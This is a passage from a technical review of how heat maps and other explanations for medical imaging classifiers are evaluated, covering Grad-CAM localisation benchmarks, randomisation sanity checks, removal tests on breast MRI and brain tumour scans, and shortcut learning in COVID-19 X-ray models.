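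Error bars help with this, within limits. The usual method retrains the model many times on resampled patients and measures how much each curve moves, which is slow. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method. It averages the model's trees during training instead of summing them, which makes it possible to derive a confidence interval for each curve in a time that does not grow with the number of patients. These intervals estimate how far a curve might move with a different sample of patients, but not how it would change with another fitting method or another set of inputs.

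Lengerich and colleagues applied that harder check to the asthma pattern and report that the apparent benefits of asthma, chest pain and lung disease persist whichever class of model or fitting algorithm they use. The pattern is therefore very likely a real feature of the hospital records, but it is still the wrong basis for deciding whether to send an asthma patient home.

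## Heat maps on chest X-rays tested for location and dependence on the model

An X-ray classifier, unlike the pneumonia score, has no terms that a doctor can add up to check its result, so developers usually attach a heat map instead. The default method for chest X-rays is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues presented in *Grad-CAM* (2016) as a way to explain many kinds of image network without changing or retraining them. Researchers have mostly tested such maps by comparing them with radiologists' outlines, or by damaging the network to see whether the map changes.

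### How Grad-CAM produces a map

Grad-CAM was built for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, layer after layer. The last of these layers outputs a stack of feature maps. Each one is a coarse grid, often 7 by 7 cells for a whole X-ray, whose numbers record how strongly one learned feature appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM turns the stack into a heat map for one finding in five steps:

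1. For every cell, it computes the gradient, which is how fast the finding's score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients across each feature map, which gives that map a single weight.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell.
4. It replaces negative totals with zero.
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

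In symbols, the weights and the map are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Here *y*ᶜ is the score for finding *c*, *A*ᵏ is feature map *k*, *i* and *j* are the row and column, and *Z* is the number of cells. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

This invented example has two feature maps of four cells each, and the finding is a collapsed lung.

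| Cell | Feature 1 | Its gradient | Feature 2 | Its gradient | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | −0.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gradients average 0.5 for feature 1 and −0.3 for feature 2. The upper left cell therefore gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 0 = 2.0, and the finished heat map highlights the upper left of the X-ray.

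A gradient map shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and it does not use the feature maps. An occlusion map shows how much the score falls when each patch of the image is covered in turn. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM marked much the same areas as occlusion with a small fraction of the computation.

### What the map leaves out

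In the example, the lower left cell counted against a collapsed lung, but the finished map gives it the same colour as a cell with no influence. The map also doesn't show how the network used the bright cell. Feature 1 might respond to the edge of the collapsed lung or to a chest drain in the same place, and the map would look the same. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation with photographs, where Grad-CAM can easily locate a cat but its coarse map leaves unclear why the network chose the label "tiger cat".

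Software often rescales a map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, which hides the strength of the evidence. If every value in both feature maps halved and the gradients stayed the same, the evidence for a collapsed lung would also halve, but the rescaled map would look the same.

Even the location is less certain than it looks on the overlay, because earlier layers mix information from neighbouring areas. A cell over one lung may have responded to pixels well outside it. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray model that avoids this problem in much the same way as BagNets. It scores each patch of the image separately and averages the scores, so nothing outside a patch can affect that patch's score.

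For some networks, Grad-CAM describes the final step of the computation exactly. DenseNet-121, which many chest X-ray studies use, averages each feature map and then combines the averages with fixed weights. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative totals, the cells of its map add up to the finding's score, apart from a constant. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that for such networks the map only rearranges the score and is not independent evidence about the decision. A clinician who takes a bright map as confirmation of a high score counts the same evidence twice.

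### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021, final version 2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven heat-map methods on ten findings in X-rays from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital. They ran three of the methods, including Grad-CAM, on three network architectures, and the other four on DenseNet-121 only. Researchers still use the data from this comparison.

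Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others independently outlined the same findings, and the team scored these outlines and the heat maps against the reference. Radiologists disagree about where a finding ends, so the second group's score is a more realistic target for the heat maps than a perfect score.

The stricter measure was overlap, or intersection over union. It divides the area shared by the map and the reference outline by the total area they cover together, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means an exact match. Computing it requires a brightness threshold to turn the map into a region. The hit rate is the share of findings for which the map's single brightest point falls inside the reference outline. The two measures can disagree. One map of fluid around the lung had an overlap of only 0.078 but still scored a hit.

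Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best. In the paper's preprint, its overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate. Grad-CAM also did worse when a finding was small, had a complex shape or appeared in several places. The team counted only findings that the network had detected, so missed diagnoses don't explain the gap.

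The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the heat maps' overlap with the outlines was only 0.163 and their hit rate 0.357. A coarse grid cannot trace a thin tube, which may account for much of the low overlap. But the network may also have relied on something else that tends to accompany tubes, in which case the heat maps were accurate in highlighting other areas. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether a poorly placed map results from the model or the heat-map method. The same difficulty applies to the lung lesions and to every study that compares heat maps with outlines.

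Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis (part of a lung loses its air) and consolidation (fluid or other material fills the air spaces). The advantage for consolidation was 56.1%. Both findings can have blurred borders, so the two groups of radiologists may simply have drawn different outlines. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding.

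Chapagai and colleagues have since repeated the general result. Using 520 findings from the same benchmark, they measured a Grad-CAM hit rate of 0.575 for DenseNet-121, against 0.888 for radiologists. A vision transformer, a newer type of image network, reached only 0.381. Across the hospitals in the study, DenseNet-121's hit rate varied widely by finding, from 0.964 for enlarged hearts to 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining.

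The measures used can make a heat map look more or less accurate than it is. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around each map's bright area and compared it with a radiologist's box. With DenseNet-121, the median Grad-CAM box was 2.8 times as large as the radiologist's. A box of that size cannot have an overlap score above 1/2.8, or about 0.36, even if it is perfectly centred.

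Anatomy can make heat maps seem better at locating findings than they are. The heart is in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a program can locate an enlarged heart without examining the image. Qiu tested for this by keeping each predicted box at its original size but moving it to a shifted, random or central position. For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed position scored 100%. On ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the best of the moved boxes for only two to four of seven findings. On Saporta and colleagues' data, they did so for two of eight. Radiologists passed the same test for four to seven findings, so the test is hard but far from impossible.

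### Randomising the network

A heat map might highlight the right area of an X-ray without depending on the network it is supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that some heat maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture. An edge detector doesn't use a trained network, so its output can't explain one.

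In their first test, the researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from last to first, and redraw the heat map at each stage. By the end, the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that depended on that learning should look very different.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images. The network trains until it has memorised the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but it can only guess on new ones. If a heat map stays the same when the diagnoses attached to CT scans are random, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

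On photographs and small pictures of digits and clothing, gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the researchers damaged the model's weights. Guided backpropagation, which produces crisper maps by discarding negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps, and those of a hybrid with Grad-CAM, did not change however severe the damage was.

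Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank baseline. After several rounds of damage to the network, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative values was scrambled. A person judging by eye could easily have accepted the map even though the network was ruined.

Later critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model but dispute what failing the test means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. If a picture contains only a digit on a blank background, a method may highlight the digit for both a trained and an untrained network because there is nothing else to mark, so the two maps match.

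Yona and Greenfeld paired photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both objects for untrained ones, so it passed the test of dependence on the model, as did the plain gradient. They concluded that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to choose between methods.

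Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test's scoring favours noisy methods over clean ones. A method scores better the less similar its maps are before and after randomisation, and two maps of random noise are about as dissimilar as maps can be. A useless method that produces only noise can therefore get an excellent score.

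They also showed that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same when layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, randomising the later layers cannot make the network respond to it, so the grass should stay dark on the map. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation but clearly outperformed several gradient methods when the researchers blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. A hospital's choice of method would therefore have depended on which test it used.

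*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) offers two fixes. One averages over noisy copies to make the score less sensitive to noise. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes once the weights are random, instead of comparing the two maps for similarity. Passing either version still doesn't prove that a method is faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the original checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

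### Both kinds of test on the same X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heat-map methods. They used 10,675 X-rays from a pneumothorax collection and 14,863 from a pneumonia collection. They tested whether the maps marked the location of the abnormality and whether the maps changed when the model's weights were randomised. They also measured repeatability, meaning whether two training runs of the same architecture give similar maps, and reproducibility, meaning whether two different architectures do.

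To test location, they compared each map with the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data. This average shows where pneumothorax or pneumonia usually appears and does not depend on the individual patient. A method passed the randomisation test if damaging the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would.

| Method | Better located than the average outline | Randomisation, pneumothorax | Randomisation, pneumonia |
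|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| XRAI | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |

XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, was the only method to beat the average outline on both collections, but it also failed the randomisation test on both. A hospital that picked the method whose maps best matched its radiologists would have chosen one that seemed to depend too little on the network. On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad produced better-located maps from an untrained network than from a trained one.

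None of the methods matched networks trained specifically to outline abnormalities. For pneumothorax, such a network scored 0.404 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.224 for XRAI and 0.142 for the average outline. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend using such a network when the aim is to locate an abnormality, but its outline does not explain a different network's diagnosis.

The randomisation columns support the critics. Guided backpropagation failed on photographs but passed here, and the plain gradient failed on one set of chest X-rays and passed on the other. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) applied four trustworthiness criteria to bone and joint images. XRAI and integrated gradients both passed the sensitivity test, but no method met all four criteria. A pass or fail seems to depend on the particular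 combination of method, network, images and threshold, so a vendor cannot use a published study's result as evidence for its own product.

Repeatability is harder to interpret. Most methods produced quite different maps for two separately trained networks of the same design. This would worry a hospital that updates its software, since the marked areas might move with every update. But the two networks can rely on different features, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations don't have to match.

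### Altered X-rays and a commercial prototype

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested seven saliency methods on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images. They left the networks intact and subtly altered the images, sometimes to change the prediction and sometimes to change the map. Two radiologists examined 270 pairs of chest X-rays and correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time.

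If a heat map tracks the model, it should change more when the prediction changes more. The team measured this with a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On the chest X-rays, no method scored above 0.25 when the alterations targeted the prediction, or above 0.12 when they targeted the map.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI*, also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor. Altering the X-rays lowered its AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its heat maps. Clinicians using it would have seen the same reassuring heat maps beside worse predictions. The researchers had no access to the prototype's internal architecture. An outside auditor with only black-box access could therefore run the same kind of test, provided the software displays its heat maps.

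The result does not prove that the prototype's maps marked the wrong areas. A region can support a diagnosis less strongly while the rescaled picture stays the same, as the halved feature maps showed. The correlation compares maps using a measure of how differently two distributions are spread, and that measure would also miss such a change. The team also built the alterations to cause trouble, and ordinary differences between X-ray machines might be less damaging. Still, a clinician cannot use a map as a warning if it stays the same while the predictions get worse.

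### Which results bear on faithfulness

Overlap and hit rate measure only location, so they are evidence of plausibility. Moving the box corrects for anatomy but does not test the network's reasoning. Randomisation provides some evidence about faithfulness, mainly by exposing methods that ignore the network. Zhang and colleagues' test is a closer check of faithfulness because it compares changes in the map with changes in the output, although it cannot establish that the network used the marked area. Removal tests, which hide parts of the image, address that question more directly.

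Qiu's study shows that a heat map can be better at locating abnormalities yet less faithful to the classifier. Qiu multiplied a classifier's map by one from a separate network, which was trained without diagnoses and marked whatever looked unusual compared with other people's X-rays. The combined map overlapped with radiologists' boxes better than Grad-CAM did, but of the three methods tested, it agreed least with the effect of hiding patches from the classifier. This is unsurprising, because one of the two maps came from a network that had no part in the prediction.

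Some heat maps do well on both location and dependence on the model. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) requires a map to overlap with marked findings better than displaced boxes do, to match radiologists' detailed outlines, and to highlight patches whose removal affects the output. Every medical vision-language model in the study failed at least one of these tests, but the ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three. The poor results for location therefore don't justify assuming that every heat map of a chest X-ray classifier is unfaithful.

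A location test can also test faithfulness if researchers first show that the location matters to the model. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* uses an image-editing model to alter the region a radiologist marked and check that the answer depends on it. A heat map that misses such a region has missed something the model used, which the radiologist's outline alone could not show.

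### Whether a map can warn of a wrong diagnosis

Vendors often present heat maps as a safeguard, assuming that a clinician will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. To test a simple version of this idea, Chapagai and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, then evaluated 303,768 decisions per model on test images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms.

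For each decision, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the map's total that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps had medians of 1.55 to 1.67, whether the alarm was correct or false. These maps had passed weight randomisation, so they depended on what the network had learned, but they didn't show when it was wrong.

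The model's confidence was more useful than its heat maps for reducing false flags. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest scores relative to the threshold reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose maps concentrated most on the chest reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by the map slightly raised the share of false flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

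Chapagai and colleagues also trained an error detector at the NIH that combined confidence with the map measurement. Compared with confidence alone, adding the map measurement never raised the detector's AUROC on flagged findings by more than about 0.01, and in Hanoi it made the detector for DenseNet-121 worse. More concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned from one set of patients was backwards for the other. However, the measurement is based only on whether a map falls on the chest, so a radiologist who sees the colour over the wrong lung might still catch an error that it misses.

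## Heat maps on breast MRI tested by altering the image

If a heat map correctly marks what a network relied on, hiding the marked areas should change the output more than hiding other areas of the same size. Removal tests check this by hiding areas of the scan and running the network again. But hiding an area means putting something else there, such as black pixels or a blur, and the result can depend on which replacement is used.

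### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, set out the two versions that researchers use most. The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the image's pixels or patches by their value on the heat map, highest first.
2. Record the network's probability for the diagnosis on the unaltered image.
3. Replace the top few percent of the ranking with a filler, such as black, and record the probability again.
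4. Continue down the ranking until the filler covers the whole image.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction replaced, and compute the area under the curve.

If *p*ₖ is the probability after *k* of *n* equal steps, the area is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

A small area is good because it means the probability fell as soon as the top-ranked parts disappeared. The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original parts in the same order, so a large area is good. Neither area is related to AUROC.

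Petsiuk and colleagues chose a constant colour for deletion and a blur for insertion. The network might classify an oval piece of a photograph restored to a blank canvas as a balloon, and a blurred canvas avoids such sharp edges. They found blurring too weak for deletion because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred area from its surroundings.

### Two maps that swap places

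In this invented example, a network scores a breast MRI slice for malignancy. The score starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.5 for the bright centre of a mass and by 0.3 for its spiky edge, giving 0.9. The slice has four equal regions: the centre, the edge and two regions of healthy tissue that do not affect the score. Heat map P ranks the centre first and the edge second, and heat map Q reverses that order.

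Blacking out a region removes everything it contributed. Blurring smooths away the spikes at the edge, which removes the edge's full contribution of 0.3. But it leaves the centre almost as bright as before, so it removes only 0.1 of the centre's 0.5.

| Map and filler | Intact | 1 region replaced | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, black | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.275** |
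| Q, black | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| P, blur | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Q, blur | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.575** |

Map P scores better when parts of the image are blacked out, and map Q scores better when they are blurred, although the network and both maps stay the same. Neither map is wrong, because the centre affects this network's output more with blacking out and the edge affects it more with blurring.

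Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that the best-scoring method also depends on the filler in linear models, which multiply each pixel *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and add up the results. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so methods that rank pixels by that product, such as integrated gradients, score best on deletion. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the output by *w*ᵢ times the noise, so a plain gradient map, which ranks pixels by *w*ᵢ alone, scores best. They also compared more than 15 heat-map methods on an ordinary image network trained on photographs and found that the deletion ranking varied greatly with the filler.

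### Seven methods and four ways of hiding a patch

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, from September 2026, measured how much the filler matters on real breast scans. The researchers took 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts from the public ODELIA challenge dataset, each labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and used 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. They trained a vision transformer that processes a scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. It labelled 57% of the test scans correctly, with an AUROC of 0.81 for malignant lesions and 0.69 for each of the other labels. Although this performance is mediocre, a heat map can still describe a weak model faithfully.

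A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention weights to set how much each patch draws on the others. Two of the seven methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout, build a map from these weights alone. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine the weights with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of an average gradient.

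The researchers hid patches 5% at a time, in four ways. In three, they painted the patches black, white or the scan's own lowest intensity. The black and white values were far outside the range of any test scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patches unpainted but stops the network from using them. The table gives deletion scores for four of the heat-map methods and for a random ranking. It leaves out GMAR, for which the paper prints two different attention-masking scores, and the two attention-only methods, which the researchers tested separately.

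| Ranking (lower is better) | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that rankings depend strongly on how one hides the patches. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM were the top two every time. They swapped places, but their scores never differed by more than 0.010, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

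The filler had a much larger effect on whether the test could distinguish a good map from a random one. With black filler, every score lay between 0.346 and 0.358, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. A hospital that ran only this version might conclude that none of the methods worked. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat the random ranking by 0.176. According to the paper, black probably did poorly because patches of a fixed colour made the scans so unlike real ones that they disturbed the network wherever they appeared.

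Attention masking therefore looks like the best of the four, and the researchers used it for their remaining tests. But it requires access to the network's internals and does not work on convolutional networks such as DenseNet-121, which have no attention weights to mask.

Which method did best also depended on how the researchers scored the test, though the differences were again small. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, 0.637 against 0.621 for gradient attention rollout. When only the first 30% of patches counted, gradient attention rollout had the better deletion score, 0.110 against 0.117.

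They are larger in an earlier comparison, *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025), which tested the same two methods on four transformers and concluded that Grad-CAM did better on all of them. Its tables are less clear. On breast ultrasound images, Grad-CAM had the better insertion score for all four networks but the better deletion score for only two. For the Swin network, gradient attention rollout had the better deletion score (0.56 against 0.65) and Grad-CAM had the better insertion score (0.69 against 0.50).

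The breast MRI study also found that some comparisons between methods are uneven, because Grad-CAM can produce different maps for "malignant" and "benign", while last-layer attention and attention rollout produce the same map for every label. To correct for this, the researchers averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three labels. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was close to random and much worse than last-layer attention's 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage seems to come from producing maps specific to a diagnosis, although the averaging may itself have damaged the maps.

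### Images unlike any in the training data

The black patches illustrate the main objection to removal tests. A network learns from intact scans, so its training does not determine how it should respond to scans with holes. When the probability falls, the patches may have covered the evidence for the diagnosis, or the network may be responding to an image unlike any in its training data.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this second effect can be. They took ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, so the first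 network had failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

To score heat maps with the remove and retrain (ROAR) test, researchers draw a map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked pixels, train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A good map should lower accuracy more than replacing pixels at random does. Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random replacement, although they had appeared to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of a map, did far better than random.

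The weakness of ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a retrained network instead of the one the heat maps describe. Suppose a network diagnoses a collapsed lung from the chest drain, and a faithful map marks the drain. When the drains are removed from the images, a retrained network can learn to recognise the edge of the lung instead. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues reply that when accuracy does fall, the original network very likely used the removed pixels too. They also repeat the test with increasing shares of the image removed, which should eventually remove any duplicate evidence. This is a reasonable defence of ROAR as a way to compare methods over a whole dataset, but it offers little help to someone who wants to know what one particular network used.

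Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If the map correctly marks the object, the hole is always on the object's side, so the retrained network can get the answer from the hole's position, and the correct map again gets a poor score.

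Their alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), fills each hole with a slightly noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the hole's outline hard to detect. They found that with this filler, skipping retraining changed the results little and reduced computation by up to 99%. This matters in practice because the amount of computation ROAR needs has confined it to small experiments, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests.

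A heat map's ROAD score can also improve without the map becoming more informative about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), blurring finished heat maps or spreading their highest values over neighbouring pixels improved the score in most comparisons. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a compromise called Eval-X, which trains a single substitute network on images with about half their pixels hidden at random. That network is trained to handle missing pixels, but it is not the network that the heat maps are meant to explain.

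No filler seems to avoid the problem entirely. Picard and colleagues compared 11 fillers and found that the more information a standard filler removed, the less the images resembled the training data. Insertion rankings were steadier than deletion rankings, but about 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar images, because the test begins with an image made entirely of filler. Realistic filler from an image generator can put back the feature it is meant to remove. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator will replace the snow with more snow. A filler that Picard and colleagues computed separately for each network better balanced removing information against keeping the images familiar, but there was still a trade-off.

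Removing part of the image can help show whether a badly placed heat map is due to the heat-map method or the network, which location scores alone cannot show. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, studied 1,345 mammogram views that contained cancer. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on or near the cancer in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of views of non-dense breasts. Differences between the two groups' cancers and images explained about half of this gap, and the rest was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

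Jaheen then replaced each cancer in the image with the surrounding tissue and compared the fall in the malignancy score with the fall from filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The classifiers relied less on the cancer when the breast was dense. Some of the badly placed maps may therefore have accurately described classifiers that were using something other than the cancer.

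### Better-placed maps of brain tumours

Developers can also train a network to produce better heat maps. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested one such method on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three kinds of brain tumour. The method flips or crops each slice during training and penalises the network if the Grad-CAM map does not change in the same way. It does not use the tumour's outline. The table compares the result with an ordinary network of the same design. The iterative removal test divides the slice into 70 regions and hides them in order of average heat.

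| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Iterative removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but the removal tests did not consistently show that they had become more faithful. The insertion score improved, the deletion score got worse and the iterative removal score stayed the same. The changes of 0.05 were smaller than the typical variation between the study's five splits of the data, so they may be noise.

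The two columns describe different networks, so the removal scores are harder to compare. If one network's confidence falls more slowly whichever part of the slice is removed, its deletion score will be worse even if its maps are equally faithful. A random-ranking score for each network, like the one in the breast MRI study, would have shown how much of the difference came from the networks rather than the maps.

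Faithful maps also need not stay inside the tumour in this dataset. Earlier research found that a network can predict the tumour type from the rest of the slice, partly because of how the dataset's makers selected the slices. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, but the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time.

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, found that maps can also highlight abnormal areas when the diagnosis is wrong. They drew 1,528 integrated-gradients maps for three networks on VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays in which radiologists have boxed the abnormal areas. Even for correct predictions, no network's maps had more than about 15% of their weight inside the boxes. But when a network predicted the wrong finding, its maps still had more weight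 on abnormal areas than expected by chance. A radiologist who saw colour over a real abnormality might take it as support for the wrong label.

These results concern location, although the study is titled as a faithfulness benchmark. The study's main evidence about faithfulness comes from randomising the networks' weights, a check that DenseNet-121 narrowly failed and the other two networks passed by a wider margin.

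### Scoring built-in and post-hoc explanations together

*SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) used removal scores to compare post-hoc methods with a model that is interpretable by design, although the scores may not be comparable across the two. In the model, also called SMILE, a selection network picks a fixed number of patches from each image, and the diagnosis is computed from those patches alone. For COVID-19 patients, it uses 30 of the 100 patches in a picture assembled from CT slices, along with 20 of 81 clinical measurements.

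For comparison, the researchers applied LIME and SHAP to a second model with the same encoders but no selection step. They kept only the patches each explanation marked as important and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell.

| Average fall in probability (lower is better) | LIME | SHAP | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 CT images | 36.4% | 48.1% | 30.2% |
| Glaucoma images | 12.0% | 15.1% | 9.2% |

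The selection step gives SMILE an advantage in this test, although Yang and colleagues present the comparison as fair because the two models differ only in that step. SMILE was trained on images reduced to a few patches, so the reduced test images resemble its training data. The second model was trained on whole images, so its predicted probability may fall because the reduced images are unfamiliar, even if LIME and SHAP marked the right patches. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR to avoid this problem.

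SMILE's own score is also puzzling. If the model computes its diagnosis from the selected patches alone, discarding the others should cause no fall. Perhaps the selection network runs again on the reduced image and picks different patches, in which case the score would partly measure how stable the selection is.

A fairer test would train the second model on images with hidden patches, as Eval-X does, and report results for a random selection of patches with both models. Researchers could also apply LIME and SHAP to SMILE itself, so that all three explanations describe the same model.

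Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about what the patches contribute. The selection network processes the whole scan before it chooses, so the positions of the chosen patches could encode the diagnosis, much like the hole in Rong and colleagues' example. SMILE was 92.4% accurate on the COVID-19 data, and a version with random selections was 80.3% accurate. The choice of patches and measurements clearly matters, but this result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the patches' content and how much from their position.

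Built-in maps do not always score better in such comparisons. *GRAPE* (2026) describes a prototype model whose maps scored 3.1 percentage points worse on deletion than a comparison model's, on 200 chest X-rays of patients with active tuberculosis. Both models' confidence stayed so high as the marked areas were removed that their deletion scores exceeded 0.92. When a network reacts so little to missing parts of an X-ray, the deletion test can measure almost nothing about either kind of explanation.

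## COVID-19 X-ray models that relied on shortcuts

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they relied heavily on text markers, image borders and other features unrelated to the disease. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, is the strongest case for post-hoc explanations because heat maps and generated images helped the team identify these shortcuts.

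### Positive and negative X-rays from different sources

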